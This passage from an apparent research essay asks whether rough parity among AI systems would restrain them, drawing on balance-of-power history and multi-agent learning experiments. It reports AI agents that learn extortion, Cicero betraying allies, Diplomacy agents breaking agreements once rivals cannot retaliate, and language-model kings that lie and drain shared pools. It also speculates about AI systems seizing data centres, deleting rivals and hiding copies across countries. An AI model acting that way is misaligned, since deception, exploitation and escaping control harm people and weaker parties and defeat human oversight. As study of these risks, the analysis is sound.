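European states also balanced selectively. *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing* (Levy and Thompson, 2007) reports that great powers regularly opposed land powers that approached hegemony in Europe, but not weaker leading land powers, and not sea powers that threatened to dominate the wider world. *Balancing on Land and at Sea* (Levy and Thompson, 2010), which covers five centuries, finds that when power in the global maritime system was more concentrated, alliances against the leading sea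 power were fewer and smaller, and states allied with it more often than against it.

Levy and Thompson argue that leading sea powers tend to attract partners instead of opponents because they want access to markets more than their rivals' territory. A leading AI system that sold useful services and seized nothing might do the same, perhaps until it was too strong to oppose.

Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni disputed the conclusions of Wohlforth and his co-authors in a 2009 comment, and they replied in the same journal. Balance-of-power theory can be read as claiming only that the threat of domination gives states a motive to resist, or also that resistance normally succeeds. The Chinese case supports the first claim, because alliances formed against Qin, but counts against the second, because they failed.

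Nexon (2009), in *The Balance of Power in the Balance*, reviewed four books and found strong evidence against the view that balance is the normal condition of international politics. In a blog post about the review, *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* (Duck of Minerva, 2009), Nexon allowed that a weaker theory might survive if it separated the pressures Waltz described from his prediction that they lead to balance. But the claim about AI systems depends on that prediction, since an alliance that forms but is defeated does not protect its members.

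### Whether equality prevents war

A balance can last through many wars. Poland ceased to exist as a state in the eighteenth century while the balance among its larger neighbours continued. Waltz mainly predicts that no state will come to dominate the others, which is compatible with a lot of fighting.

Hans Morgenthau thought states restrain one another when none can count on an easy victory, though he warned that they can never measure each other's power reliably. Kenneth Waltz expected two great powers to keep the peace better than several, partly because neither depends on allies. John Mearsheimer agrees, and considers a system of several great powers most dangerous when one of them is much stronger than the rest.

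A. F. K. Organski proposed nearly the opposite in 1958 and developed the idea with Jacek Kugler in *The War Ledger* (1980). According to their *power transition theory*, a dominant state normally shapes the international order, and peace lasts while that state is clearly stronger than any state that dislikes the order. War becomes likely when a dissatisfied challenger approaches parity. A satisfied challenger is much less dangerous, which may be why the United States could overtake Britain in the late nineteenth century without a war. The theory fits Powell's result that danger comes from a mismatch between power and benefits, because a state that has just caught up in power often still has a smaller share of the benefits.

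Moul (2003), in *Power Parity, Preponderance, and War between Great Powers, 1816-1989*, found that approximate parity encouraged war between great powers that were in dispute with one another, and he calls the evidence for this very strong. He argues that earlier tests obscured the pattern because they overlooked geography, alliances and states that were politically unable to use their resources, and because they mixed balances of power with "balances of terror", in which each side can devastate the other. Since a balance of terror is parity in the power to retaliate, Moul's result doesn't count against nuclear deterrence, but it does suggest that rough equality in armies and industry is a poor substitute for it.

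*Gravitating toward War* (Hegre, 2008) separates the effect of equality from that of size. It applies the linguist George Zipf's "gravity model" to conflict between states. In Zipf's model, contact between two cities rises with the product of their populations and falls with the distance between them. Size and distance were more strongly related to fighting than any other factor in studies of this kind. Unequal pairs of states appeared less prone to conflict than equal ones, but power itself increased the risk, so the risk still rises when only one country becomes more powerful.

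In a simplified gravity model, the risk of conflict between two agents is proportional to the product of their strengths. Two agents of strength 10 have a product of 100, while agents of strength 15 and 5 have a product of 75, so dividing the same total strength equally is riskier. Now suppose a large AI system of strength 20 faces a rival of strength 10, and is then split in half. The rival's total risk stays the same, since 10 × 20 equals 10 × 10 twice over. But the two halves can now fight each other, so in this model the total across all pairs rises from 200 to 300. Splitting the system may still be worthwhile if it prevents domination.

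Parity and conflict may also be correlated without one causing the other. Gibler (2017), in *State Development, Parity, and International Conflict*, points out that states tend to enter the international system in regional clusters. Most of Spanish America, for example, became independent between 1810 and 1825, leaving many neighbours at a similar stage of development with unsettled borders. Such neighbours tend to stay about as equal as they began, because differences in capability change little over time.

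Gibler analysed military disputes from 1816 to 2001. The statistical link between parity and disputes disappeared once he accounted for the conditions under which states had entered the international system, and he found no link between parity and war. Moul and Hegre associate parity with more conflict, and none of the three finds that equality between two states makes them more peaceful.

### Why the tests disagree

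Power is hard to measure. Defense Priorities (2024), an American think tank, lists the six indicators in the widely used Composite Index of National Capability: military spending, military personnel, energy consumption, iron and steel production, urban population and total population. The index averages a state's share of the world total on each. A state with 20 percent of the world's soldiers, city dwellers and people but 5 percent of the rest scores 12.5 percent, the same as a state with 12.5 percent of everything, though the two would fight very different wars. An index of AI capability that averages test scores may likewise hide a large advantage in the one skill that would decide a conflict.

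Distance also affects the balance of power, because an army weakens as it moves away from its base. Political scientists call this the *loss-of-strength gradient*. *Power, Parity, and Place* (2025) argues that scholars still disagree about parity and preponderance partly because they generally overlook this effect. Suppose A has a strength of 20 at home and B has 10, but each loses half its strength by the time it reaches the other. At B's border they are equal, at 10 each. At A's border A is four times as strong as B. Comparing their strength at home would give a ratio of two to one, which is wrong at both borders.

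Studies of pairs of states can also miss what happens in the whole system. The First World War began when Austria-Hungary attacked Serbia, a much weaker state, but it became a war between two coalitions of roughly comparable strength. Gibler credits a colleague, Marc Hutchison, with the observation that most wars are between unequal states and coalitions.

The number of powers may also matter. *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd* argues from three historical cases, one in the eastern Mediterranean and two in East Asia, that systems of three powers are more prone to war than systems of two or many. The two weaker powers usually ally against the strongest, but if one of the three suddenly declines, the other two race to prey on it. Although three cases are few, they give a reason to doubt that results for pairs of states apply to a contest among three or four leading AI systems.

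Finally, the answer depends on which cases a study includes. Moul examined great powers that already had a dispute. If equally powerful states avoid minor disputes because they fear each other, the disputes they do have will tend to be serious. The invented figures below show how this could mislead.

| | Equal pairs | Unequal pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Number of pairs | 100 | 100 |
| Disputes | 10 | 30 |
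| Wars | 5 | 6 |
| Wars per dispute | 50% | 20% |
| Wars per pair | 5% | 6% |

The equal pairs fought slightly fewer wars, but anyone who looked only at disputes would conclude that parity makes war much more likely. Moul's finding may therefore reflect how equals behave once a crisis has begun more than how often they get into one. Gibler's finding on war is harder to explain this way, because he did not limit his study to states already in dispute.

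### The Concert of Europe

The best historical example of common rules among rough equals is the Concert of Europe. Austria, Britain, Prussia and Russia, the great powers that had defeated Napoleon, agreed in 1815 to meet regularly, and they admitted France in 1818. The five powers were to consult one another in a crisis, take no European territory without the others' consent and avoid humiliating any member. No two of them fought each other until 1854, when Britain and France joined the Ottoman Empire against Russia in the Crimean War.

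The European great powers shared norms and were not just in a military stalemate, because they objected to breaches and acted on their objections. In 1840 France supported the ruler of Egypt against the Ottoman sultan. The other four powers made an agreement without France and forced the Egyptian ruler out of Syria. France backed down, and the following year it joined them in a new treaty on the Turkish straits.

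Whether parity produced the norms is less clear. The historian Paul Schroeder argued that shared rules and restraint held the Vienna settlement of 1815 together, rather than a balance of power, since Britain and Russia were much stronger than the other three powers. The five powers may also have cooperated because they had just come through more than twenty years of war and most of their rulers feared revolution more than they feared each other.

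China had a long period of rough equality among its states, with a different result. The rival camps led by Jin and Chu could not subjugate each other for about a century and made peace in 546 BC, but the balance between them soon broke down. Some Chinese thinkers taught that rulers should use force only to uphold a moral order, but strategists who recommended deceit had far more influence in the later wars.

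East Asia between 1300 and 1900 had order without parity. China was much stronger than its neighbours, and the Ming dynasty claimed authority over Korea and Vietnam. Kaufman and colleagues still describe the system as stable. In a chapter of their book, David Kang attributes this stability to China's power, trade, the influence of Chinese identity and an established hierarchy among the states.

Europe had an idea of legal equality among states that ancient China lacked. According to EHNE, an online encyclopedia of European history, Europeans came to see their continent as a community of sovereign states equal in right and dignity, in which peace through empire was no longer acceptable. States can be equal in right without being equal in strength, and in principle legal equality protects weak states as well as strong ones. The Congress of Vienna (1814–1815) still attracts policymakers because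 it seemed to combine equality in right with equality in strength. An essay in the magazine War on the Rocks describes a recent American proposal, guided by Henry Kissinger's study of the congress, for a balance of power that could support an order its members consider legitimate.

The Concert gave smaller peoples much less protection than it gave its members. At Vienna the great powers again divided Poland, placed Belgium under the Dutch king and gave Venice to Austria, all without the inhabitants' consent. In 1821 Austrian troops overthrew a constitutional government in Naples with the approval of Russia and Prussia, and in 1823 French troops did the same in Spain. Britain rejected its partners' claim to a general right to intervene but didn't stop them. Europeans showed even less restraint outside Europe. Hui notes that they used brutal methods against colonial populations that they rarely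 used on one another, which supports the objection that equals may divide up the weak.

Outsiders did sometimes benefit. When the Belgians revolted in 1830, the five powers recognised their independence and later guaranteed their neutrality, largely because none of them wanted another to control the country. The Congress of Vienna had also condemned the slave trade, though it set no date for ending it. The victims could not retaliate against any European power. They gained this much because the British public had campaigned against the trade and Britain was one of the two strongest states there. This gives some support to Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's hope that a minority of friendly AI systems could protect humans, but Britain had far more influence than an average member.

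### Where AI systems differ from states

Relations between states usually change slowly. The Concert had nearly the same members for four decades, and Gibler describes state capabilities as "largely static". Diplomats therefore had time to learn what to expect from one another. Kimi K3.1 Pro's near-parity with the leading models lasted only about six weeks. If AI systems change places this often, they will have less time to establish norms. But they might interact much faster than governments do, and learn as much about one another in days as diplomats did in years.

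Territory gives states protection that software mostly lacks. An invader has to cross it, supply an army and then govern people who may rebel. Qin needed more than a century to overcome these obstacles. AI systems on the same network can reach one another almost at once, and a captured data centre has no population to resist its new owner, so each victory could provide resources for the next, as Qin's did. The defender might disable its hardware before losing it, but states have similarly burned their own crops, and that has not always stopped invaders.

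European states also usually survived defeat. France lost everything it had conquered under Napoleon, but within three years of his final defeat it was taking part in the victors' decisions. A state that expects its enemy to survive has a reason to treat it as a future partner. Hui suggests that European rulers spared defeated armies partly because they needed defeated states as allies.

A victorious AI system might delete its rival or retrain it to serve the victor's goals. But the rival might keep hidden copies of itself in several countries, which would make it harder to destroy than Chu or Zhao. The historical comparison most favours parity if such copies exist, attackers know about them, and the surviving copies can control enough hardware to retaliate.

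Some differences between AI and states favour balance. Russia and the United States helped prevent the domination of Europe by entering its politics from outside, and new AI developers can appear much faster than new great powers. Followers can also copy a leader's methods more quickly. Qin's neighbours were too damaged to reform by the time they recognised the danger, whereas the best open-weight models have recently trailed closed ones by only a few months. Faster copying helps only if the leader needs longer than the followers' delay to turn its advantage into control.

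## Reinforcement learning agents in social dilemmas

Nobody can rerun Qin's conquest with more equal states, but researchers can run similar experiments with artificial agents. They can give several agents identical abilities, let them play thousands of games, and then repeat the process with one condition changed.

Most of these experiments use *reinforcement learning*. An agent starts out acting more or less at random, and a training algorithm gradually makes it more likely to repeat choices that earned high payoffs. *Independent* learners treat the other agents as a fixed part of their surroundings, even though those agents are also learning.

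Independent learners usually end in mutual defection, even in repeated games where reciprocity would pay. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, derive a condition that explains why. Suppose cooperating costs player A an amount c and gives player B a benefit b, and the same holds in the other direction. Let r be B's degree of reciprocity, meaning how much likelier B is to cooperate after A cooperates than after A defects. One more act of cooperation costs A the amount c and brings back b × r, so cooperating more pays only if

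r > c/b.

If the benefit is 2 and the cost is 1, r must exceed 0.5 for cooperation to gain points. Agents that act at random have an average r of zero, so each learner finds early on that cooperating loses points and does it less. By the time an agent might learn to reciprocate, there is little cooperation left to reward.

Language models trained in this way do the same. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained two copies of a small Google model, with about two billion parameters, on a 20-round prisoner's dilemma. Although the copies were equally matched, both learned to defect in all five runs, and each earned 1 point per round.

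### How mutual extortion turns into cooperation

A *learning-aware* agent accounts for how its actions change what the other agent learns. In 2018 Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), the first well-known method for training such agents. They found that two LOLA agents could arrive at tit-for-tat by themselves. The reason was unclear until Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues worked out an explanation in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024).

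The game was a prisoner's dilemma in which a player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the other player 2. Mutual cooperation therefore earns each player 1 point, and mutual defection earns nothing. A naive learner revises its strategy after every batch of games, while a learning-aware agent does so only after a long series of games. The learning-aware agent's training therefore reflects how its behaviour in the early games changed its opponent's behaviour in the later ones.

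When Meulemans and colleagues paired a learning-aware agent with a naive learner, the learning-aware agent learned extortion, a strategy that makes cooperation the opponent's best reply but keeps most of the gains for the extortioner. It learned this even when it began by always defecting. For example, if the extortioner returns 60 percent of its opponent's cooperation, the naive learner gives up 1 point each time it cooperates and gets back 1.2, so it gradually comes to cooperate all the time.

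Next, they let two agents that had learned extortion play each other. Two extortioners with fixed strategies would soon stop cooperating, but these two kept learning, and each now faced an opponent that reciprocated. If giving up 1 unit of payoff returns 1.2, each agent gains by cooperating a little more, for instance by sometimes cooperating after a defection. In the experiment, both agents moved from extortion to cooperation.

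However, this worked only because the agents had already learned extortion from naive opponents. Cooperation emerged reliably in pools that mixed naive and learning-aware agents, but pools of only learning-aware agents never escaped mutual defection. The agents in these pools did not revise their strategies during a series of games, so they could not observe that their behaviour affected what an opponent learned and had no reason to try anything except defection.

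LOLA seems to be an exception, since LOLA agents can cooperate when they train only with each other. A LOLA agent models its opponent as a naive learner that starts from the opponent's current strategy and improves it step by step. Each agent therefore has a simulated naive learner to respond to, even though a pool of equals contains no real one. Meulemans and colleagues found that simulating more steps made LOLA agents worse at cooperating with each other. Two agents cooperated when they simulated few steps, but with 20 steps each tried to extort the other and both earned little.

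Meulemans and colleagues also tested larger neural networks in a game with more realistic actions. Two players collect apples, which grow faster when someone spends time cleaning a nearby river, and either player can "zap" the other to freeze it temporarily. Learning-aware agents from a mixed pool zapped each other less and shared the cleaning more fairly than agents trained with older methods. Cooperation also depended on the training method. When the researchers trained the same kind of network on the prisoner's dilemma with an older method for learning-aware agents, the whole group defected, even in a mixed pool.

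The agents that cooperated with each other continued to extort the naive learners. They had to infer from an opponent's play which kind it was. Their cooperation therefore depended on the opponent rather than on a general habit of fairness. An agent that merely adapted to them received a much smaller share. People who adjust to AI systems without considering how the systems are adjusting to them could end up in the same position.

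### Equals that have met only equals

Meulemans and colleagues built the difference between naive and learning-aware agents into their experiment. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) showed in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* that a single kind of agent can be both. Their agents, like language models, can adapt to earlier events in an episode without any change to their trained parameters (*in-context learning*). Training also changes the parameters between episodes. An agent can therefore be a naive learner within an episode and learning-aware over many episodes.

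Each episode was a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. The agents played half their episodes against another learner and half against a fixed strategy chosen at random. A fixed strategy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible results of the previous round. The agents received no information about who their opponent was. Weis and colleagues ran the experiment with 10 random starting points and two learning algorithms. The learners came to cooperate with one another under both algorithms.

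They then changed the conditions in two ways:

- Some agents trained only against another learner and never met the fixed strategies. They ended in mutual defection.
- Other agents met the same mixture of opponents, but at the start of each episode they learned either the fixed strategy's exact probabilities or that the opponent was a learner. They also ended in mutual defection.

Further experiments show how the cooperation arises. An agent trained only against random fixed strategies learned to identify its opponent's strategy within an episode and switch to the best reply. When Weis and colleagues froze this agent's parameters and trained a new agent against it, the new agent learned to extort it, because an agent that adapts this way will cooperate if its opponent makes cooperation the best reply. Two such extortioners moved towards cooperation when trained against each other.

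Agents that knew their opponent's identity had no reason to adapt. An agent that knows it faces a learner can treat all learners alike. If both agents always defect against learners, nothing either does during the episode changes the other's behaviour.

The learners were equals in all three conditions, but they cooperated only in the one where they had trained against varied opponents and had to find out what each one was like. This suggests that a group of equally capable AI systems could behave well or badly depending on how their developers trained them. Weis and colleagues are hopeful about language models because these models learn in context and absorb the behaviour of many writers. A system trained mainly against copies of itself would be closer to the agents that defected.

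These findings call for caution, partly because both studies come from the same team at Google. The agents that never met fixed strategies also missed some preliminary training on games between such strategies, so two things changed at once. The second condition does not show that Brin's proposed digital licences would do harm, because a licence would tell an agent who its opponent is but not the opponent's exact strategy. A licence could also help agents remember how a particular rival had behaved before, which was impossible in the experiment because every episode started afresh.

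### Agents that learn at different speeds

Agents can also differ in how fast they learn. Wolfe and Plotkin simulated 2,500 agents that faced the same payoffs and changed their strategies in whatever direction raised their own payoff fastest. Every agent in one population learned at a rate of 0.2, while the rates in the other ranged from 0.01 to 0.39. The payoff an agent gave up by cooperating was half the benefit it provided.

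The population with equal rates ended in permanent defection, with payoffs near zero. The population with unequal rates settled on *generous tit-for-tat*, a strategy that always returns cooperation and sometimes forgives a defection (here about half the time). Agents in this population earned nearly as much as if everyone had always cooperated.

In both populations, agents quickly stopped forgiving defections. Fast learners also stopped returning cooperation. But some slow learners had changed little by then and still reciprocated, which made cooperation worthwhile for the agents they met. When all the agents learned at the same speed, too little reciprocity survived this early phase to make cooperation worthwhile.

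Unequal rates also made cooperation more durable. Wolfe and Plotkin disturbed the strategies of random groups of agents in 500 simulations with unequal rates and 500 with equal rates. All of the populations with unequal rates recovered, and none of the others did.

Wolfe and Plotkin found that small random errors in learning could also produce cooperation in a population with equal rates, though not in an isolated pair of agents. Perfect uniformity is therefore the main problem, and real AI systems would hardly be that uniform. In populations of 1,000, the same conditions nearly always led to the same outcome, while in populations of 10 the outcome often depended on chance, so the model applies better to a market with thousands of agents than to a contest among four or five leading AI systems.

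Slow learners helped here because the fast ones could not use their speed to gain an advantage over a particular rival. Garcia Segura and colleagues again used two copies of the same small model, but gave one such an advantage by training it as a "shaper". The naive copy updated after every episode, whereas the shaper updated after five and received a running count of past outcomes. The shaper earned 3.96 points per round and its opponent earned 0.10, a tenth of what it would have earned from mutual defection.

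The shaper cooperated at first, which kept its opponent cooperating, and then slowly reduced its own cooperation. Giving an ordinary learner a summary of past play did not produce the same result, so the advantage came from training over a longer horizon. The shaper and its opponent would have started out level on the usual measures of capability, such as size and test scores, so nobody could have told from those measures that one could exploit the other so thoroughly.

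The same skill can help both sides when their interests overlap more. In the *stag hunt*, two players do best if both hunt a stag, but either can safely hunt a hare alone. Two naive learners usually hunted hares and averaged 1.30 points. A shaper led its partner to hunt the stag, and both earned 3.96.

### Equal agents can settle into a hierarchy

In the game of *chicken*, two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. Going straight is best if the other swerves, but if both go straight they crash, which is the worst outcome for both. When Garcia Segura and colleagues had pairs of naive learners play it ten times, each pair settled into one agent always giving way. The winner earned about 3 points per round and the loser about 1, although only chance distinguished them at the start.

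*Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Rachum, Nakar and colleagues, 2024) studied the same game in groups of six. In each episode the agents met in random pairs, and each could play "hawk" or "dove". A hawk earned 5 against a dove, and the dove lost 2. Two doves earned nothing, and two hawks lost 10 each. An agent could observe only which of the other five it faced.

In all four groups that the paper shows in detail, every pair of agents settled on who would give way to whom. These pairings formed a pecking order much like that of hens. The 300 groups produced 248 different hierarchies, of which only 17 contained a loop, such as A dominating B, B dominating C and C dominating A. Choosing one of the 720 possible rankings at random for each group would produce about 245 different ones on average, so an agent's rank seems to have been almost entirely luck.

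These hierarchies had some features of a norm. The agents learned what to expect of each other, and a subordinate that played hawk usually met another hawk and lost 10 points. Newcomers also learned the order. When Rachum and colleagues moved two experienced agents into a group with four untrained ones, the four newcomers reproduced among themselves a median of 80 percent of the old group's relationships, compared with about 50 percent expected by chance. But each agent defended only its own position, and none punished a breach that had harmed another agent.

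The hierarchy prevented conflict but disadvantaged the agents at the bottom. If the ranking has no loops, the top agent earns 5 per round on average and the bottom one loses 2. The two lowest-ranked agents do worse than they would if everyone played dove. Taking turns as hawk would give everyone 1.5, but the agents couldn't do this because they could not remember earlier rounds. Agents with memories might find a fairer arrangement.

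Identity also had a different effect here than in the experiment by Weis and colleagues, where knowing the opponent led to defection. When Rachum and colleagues made the identity signal less reliable, the hierarchies weakened. Agents in this game need to decide who yields, and they can base a ranking on identity alone. A hierarchy among equally strong AI systems might be stable and mostly peaceful, but it would not be the mutual respect among equals that advocates of parity have in mind.

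### When agents disagree about what is fair

The prisoner's dilemma has one obvious way to cooperate, but many real negotiations have several, and the parties prefer different ones. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a game in which two players each choose a concert and get nothing unless they choose the same one.

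| | Second player chooses Bach | Second player chooses Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **First player chooses Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **First player chooses Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Three rules that treat the players impartially lead to different choices. Maximising the total payoff leads to Bach, since 5 is more than 4. Maximising the worse-off player's payoff leads to Stravinsky, since 2 is more than 1. The mathematician John Nash proposed maximising the product of the two payoffs, which leads to tossing a coin. The players then get 3 and 1.5 on average, for a product of 4.5, compared with 4 for either concert.

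Stastny and colleagues trained pairs of LOLA agents on this game and then matched agents from different pairs. Agents that had never met still cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma. In the concert game, the pairs had not all learned to choose the same concert, so agents from different pairs often failed to coordinate and earned nothing. A second learning method also did much worse when two agents had trained with different definitions of fairness. In a more complex game, its agents sometimes treated an opponent's attempt at fairness as defection and punished it.

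Equality makes this problem easier. If the payoffs are symmetric, for example 3 and 2 for one concert and 2 and 3 for the other, every impartial rule leads to the same coin toss. This fits the experiments by Hauser and colleagues, in which unequal partners had to decide whether fairness meant equal amounts or equal proportions. But even equal agents need a coin toss that both can see and a habit of following the result, which LOLA agents lack.

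One remedy is to build agents that accept more than one idea of fairness. In the tests, such agents failed to coordinate only when they had no acceptable rule in common. However, a stubborn agent can exploit a flexible one. If one agent accepts either concert and the other insists on Bach, they will always hear Bach. Developers who expect this have a reason to make their own systems stubborn, and two stubborn systems may fail to agree.

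The problem has since appeared in language models. *When Agents Lie* reports that different models playing repeated games together interpret the same public announcements in incompatible ways. AI systems made by rival companies could therefore be equally strong and equally willing to cooperate, yet still punish each other for breaking rules that only one side recognised.

### Three players and the problem of forming an alliance

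If one of several AI systems becomes dangerous, the others may need to unite against it, but forming an alliance can itself be a social dilemma. *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2020) generated 1,000 random games for three equal players, in which one player's gain is always the others' loss. In 54 percent of them, if one player stuck to a suitable fixed strategy, the other two faced a social dilemma. They would do best as allies, but each had a reason not to cooperate.

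The paper's main example is a game with chips. Each of three players starts with five chips of its own colour. On each turn, a player must either give one of these to another player or throw it away. Whoever has the most chips at the end wins a prize of 1, which is split if players tie. If everyone throws all their chips away, each gets a third. Two players who swap chips get half each and leave the third with nothing. But a player who receives a chip doesn't have to give one back.

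In an experiment by Hughes and colleagues, independent learners threw away all their chips instead of giving any to each other. When the researchers replaced one learner with a program that returned every gift, its partner soon learned to give. The learners could therefore form an alliance only when a partner already reciprocated.

The researchers solved this problem by adding contracts, which let two players agree on their next moves and which the game enforced. When only two of the three agents could sign contracts, they reliably shared the prize and shut out the third. When all three could sign, they competed for partners. In a later version, a player could break a contract but lost a point for doing so. The agents still learned to sign contracts and usually keep them, but only because the researchers sometimes forced them to make offers during training.

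These results count against the idea that coalitions keep a group of equals safe. The same contracts that would let weaker systems unite against a strong one also let two systems gang up on a third that is equally strong. And the alliances depended on an enforcer outside the game, much as the courts and markets that Brin admires depend on referees.

### Agreements and sanctions in Diplomacy

The board game Diplomacy allows a harder test because its rules don't enforce promises. Seven players each control a country on a map of Europe. They negotiate in private, then reveal their moves at the same time, and the first to hold 18 of the 34 supply centres wins (*Should I Trust You?*, 2025). Because the players start out roughly equal, they need allies to get ahead (*More Victories, Less Cooperation*, 2024). Only one can win outright, so the alliances eventually break up.

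Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy*, started with agents that had learned to play without talking, first by imitating human games and then by reinforcement learning. They let some of these agents propose agreements about the next turn, such as a promise not to attack. When agreements were binding, agents that could negotiate won up to 2.5 times as often as those that could not.

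The researchers then let some agents break agreements. The most effective of these "deviators" worked out their best move assuming that their partner would keep the agreement. They won two to three times as often as agents that always kept their agreements.

Kramár and colleagues tried two defences. Some agents simply stopped negotiating with anyone who had broken an agreement with them. Others became "sanctioning" agents after a breach, and for the rest of the game chose the moves that maximised

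their own chance of winning − the deviator's chance of winning.

Refusing to negotiate with deviators greatly reduced their advantage, and sanctioning them reduced it further. When most players were sanctioning agents, agents that broke agreements whenever it looked profitable won less often than agents that kept them.

The researchers tuned a more selective deviator to play against six sanctioning agents. It could break an agreement only when the immediate gain was large enough and the other players were too weak to retaliate much. It kept between 99.7 and 99.8 percent of its agreements. In the few games where it broke one, it usually waited until the last fifth of the game, and it won about 53 percent of those games. Overall, it won only 1 to 2 percent more often than a sanctioning agent.

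This is the best evidence from learning agents that sanctions can make rough equals keep their promises. The deviator kept its word while the others could punish it, but attacked once that power had faded. In terms of the four links in the claim about parity, the sanctions restrained the agents, but only while the balance of power lasted.

The researchers programmed the agents to sanction, so the agents did not develop this norm themselves. Each agent punished only breaches of its own agreements. Punishing left the punisher somewhat worse off, so an agent that was free to learn might stop doing it. Kramár and colleagues describe their population of sanctioning agents as only close to an equilibrium.

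Two other Diplomacy agents from 2022, both made by Meta, played at a high level without solving the problem of betrayal. Cicero negotiated with people in ordinary language, and Diplodocus played the version without talking. Meta described Cicero as trained to be "largely honest and helpful", but the survey *AI Deception* (2023) examined records of its games and found that it systematically betrayed allies once they no longer helped it win. In a game recounted in *AI Finds A Way* (2026), Diplodocus moved early into an Austrian home centre, which players would often take as an act of war, and finished in a very strong position. Agents that learn their own ways to win may not share human ideas of what counts as hostile.

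### Games in which a rival always survives

In all of these games except Diplomacy, the worst an agent can do is lower its opponent's score, and the opponent still plays the next round. Mutual extortion depends on this. An extortioner gains by keeping its victim in the game and teaching it to cooperate, and two extortioners learn to cooperate because they will keep meeting. An extortioner that could delete its rival and take over the rival's hardware might gain more by doing so than by cooperating. In Diplomacy, where players can lose everything, the learned deviator attacked when its rivals were least able to retaliate.

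The rules also stayed fixed during play. No agent could copy itself, buy more computing power or use one victory to become stronger for the next, though parity between AI systems would most likely break down in these ways. Agents that could do such things might also learn to stop each other from doing them, but a game without these options can't show whether they would.

These experiments also did not vary how much harm the agents could do to each other. They varied the training, learning speeds and available information, while the payoffs usually gave both sides similar power. They therefore show how agents with similar power behave under different conditions, but not whether unequal agents would have done better or worse. Bone and colleagues made that comparison with people by letting some players punish more severely than others, and the same design would work with learning agents.

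Most of the agents were also very simple. In the mathematical part of the study by Meulemans and colleagues, an agent's whole strategy consisted of five probabilities. The language models that Garcia Segura and colleagues trained could reply only with a single letter, so they could not explain a move, make a threat or propose a deal. The two-player games also involved no outsiders who stood to lose when the players cooperated, whereas customers lose when pricing programs learn to keep prices high.

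## Language-model agents in shared-resource, bargaining and crisis games

A large language model can play a new game without being trained on it. Researchers describe the rules in words, and the model replies with a move, usually with its reasons. In some experiments it can also send messages, make promises or lie. Unlike the agents in most reinforcement-learning experiments, it has also learned ideas about fairness and revenge from human writing.

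Agents in these experiments can be equal in that they run on the same model, have the same role (which moves they may make, and when) or have the same resources, such as money, information and weapons. Four copies of one model are equally capable, but the rules can still give one of them a more powerful role, such as king.

### Equals, bosses and kings

Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, adapted the experiment in which people played under a boss or a king. Four agents share a pool that starts at $120. In each round, an agent can take up to $30, in multiples of $3, and earns 1 point for every $3 it takes. Each dollar left in the pool is also worth 1 point, split equally among the four agents. The remaining money then doubles before the next round, up to $120, but if less than $12 remains, the pool is permanently lost. A run lasts at most 12 rounds.

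If each of the four agents takes $15, each earns 15/3 + 60/4 = 20 points, and the $60 left in the pool doubles back to $120. A total of $60 is the most they can take from a full pool without shrinking it. If one agent takes $30 while the others take $15, it earns 21.25 points and each of the others earns 16.25. If all four take $30, each earns only 10 points and the pool is empty.

Borah compared this game with three unequal versions. In the first, a boss moves last. In the second, a king moves last and can take everything that is left. In the third, only the king sees the true size of the pool, and the king can announce a false figure to the others.

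Borah tested eleven models, with five runs of each version. Compared with the game among equals, the survival rate (the share of runs in which the pool lasted all 12 rounds) fell by an average of 34.5 percent with a boss, 72.7 percent with a king and 87.3 percent with a king who could lie. The table gives results for six of the models, with the average number of rounds survived in brackets.

| Model | Equals | Boss | King | King who can lie |
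|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% (12.0) | 100% (12.0) | 100% (12.0) | 60% (8.0) |
| GPT-5 | 100% (12.0) | 100% (12.0) | 0% (3.8) | 0% (2.8) |
| o3 | 100% (12.0) | 40% (8.4) | 40% (7.2) | 20% (8.6) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% (12.0) | 40% (7.8) | 0% (2.0) | 0% (1.2) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% (12.0) | 0% (4.4) | 0% (1.0) | 0% (1.2) |
| o4-mini | 40% (8.8) | 0% (4.8) | 0% (1.2) | 0% (1.2) |

All four agents in a run used the same model, so they were equally capable in every version and differed only in role. This makes the experiment the most direct test so far of parity among language-model agents, and its results favour equality. But GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Flash each preserved the pool in all five runs with a king, and o4-mini exhausted it in three of its five runs among equals.

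The king's powers also make collapse much easier. Four agents with a $30 limit must take more than $108 of their combined $120 maximum to destroy a full pool in one round. If the other three take $15 each, a king can destroy it by taking more than $63. Borah attributes most of the damage to this unlimited taking. The boss is a fairer test of unequal roles, because the boss can take no more than anyone else. Letting the boss move last still destroyed cooperation among agents running on GPT-4o-mini, but it made no difference to survival with GPT-4o or GPT-5. Borah set the models to give their most likely answer each time, so five runs of one model are less informative than five independent trials.

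Many of the kings acted against their own interests. When the others take $15 each, $75 is left. A king who takes it all earns 25 points, but only once, while a king who takes $15 in each of the first eleven rounds and everything in the last earns 245. Borah shows one surviving run each for GPT-4o and o3, and in both the king took little until the final round. The other models seem to have understood the principle too. In a separate test, all six models in the table preferred a sustainable strategy to an immediate grab in at least 92 percent of questions, but most of them still emptied the pool as king. The human kings left part of the fund, even though they played only one round and would have earned the most by emptying it.

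So the collapses show what happens when a short-sighted agent has power. A king with more foresight might preserve the pool for years while keeping a larger share of it, and the survival rate would not reflect that inequality.

### Identical agents that did not help one another

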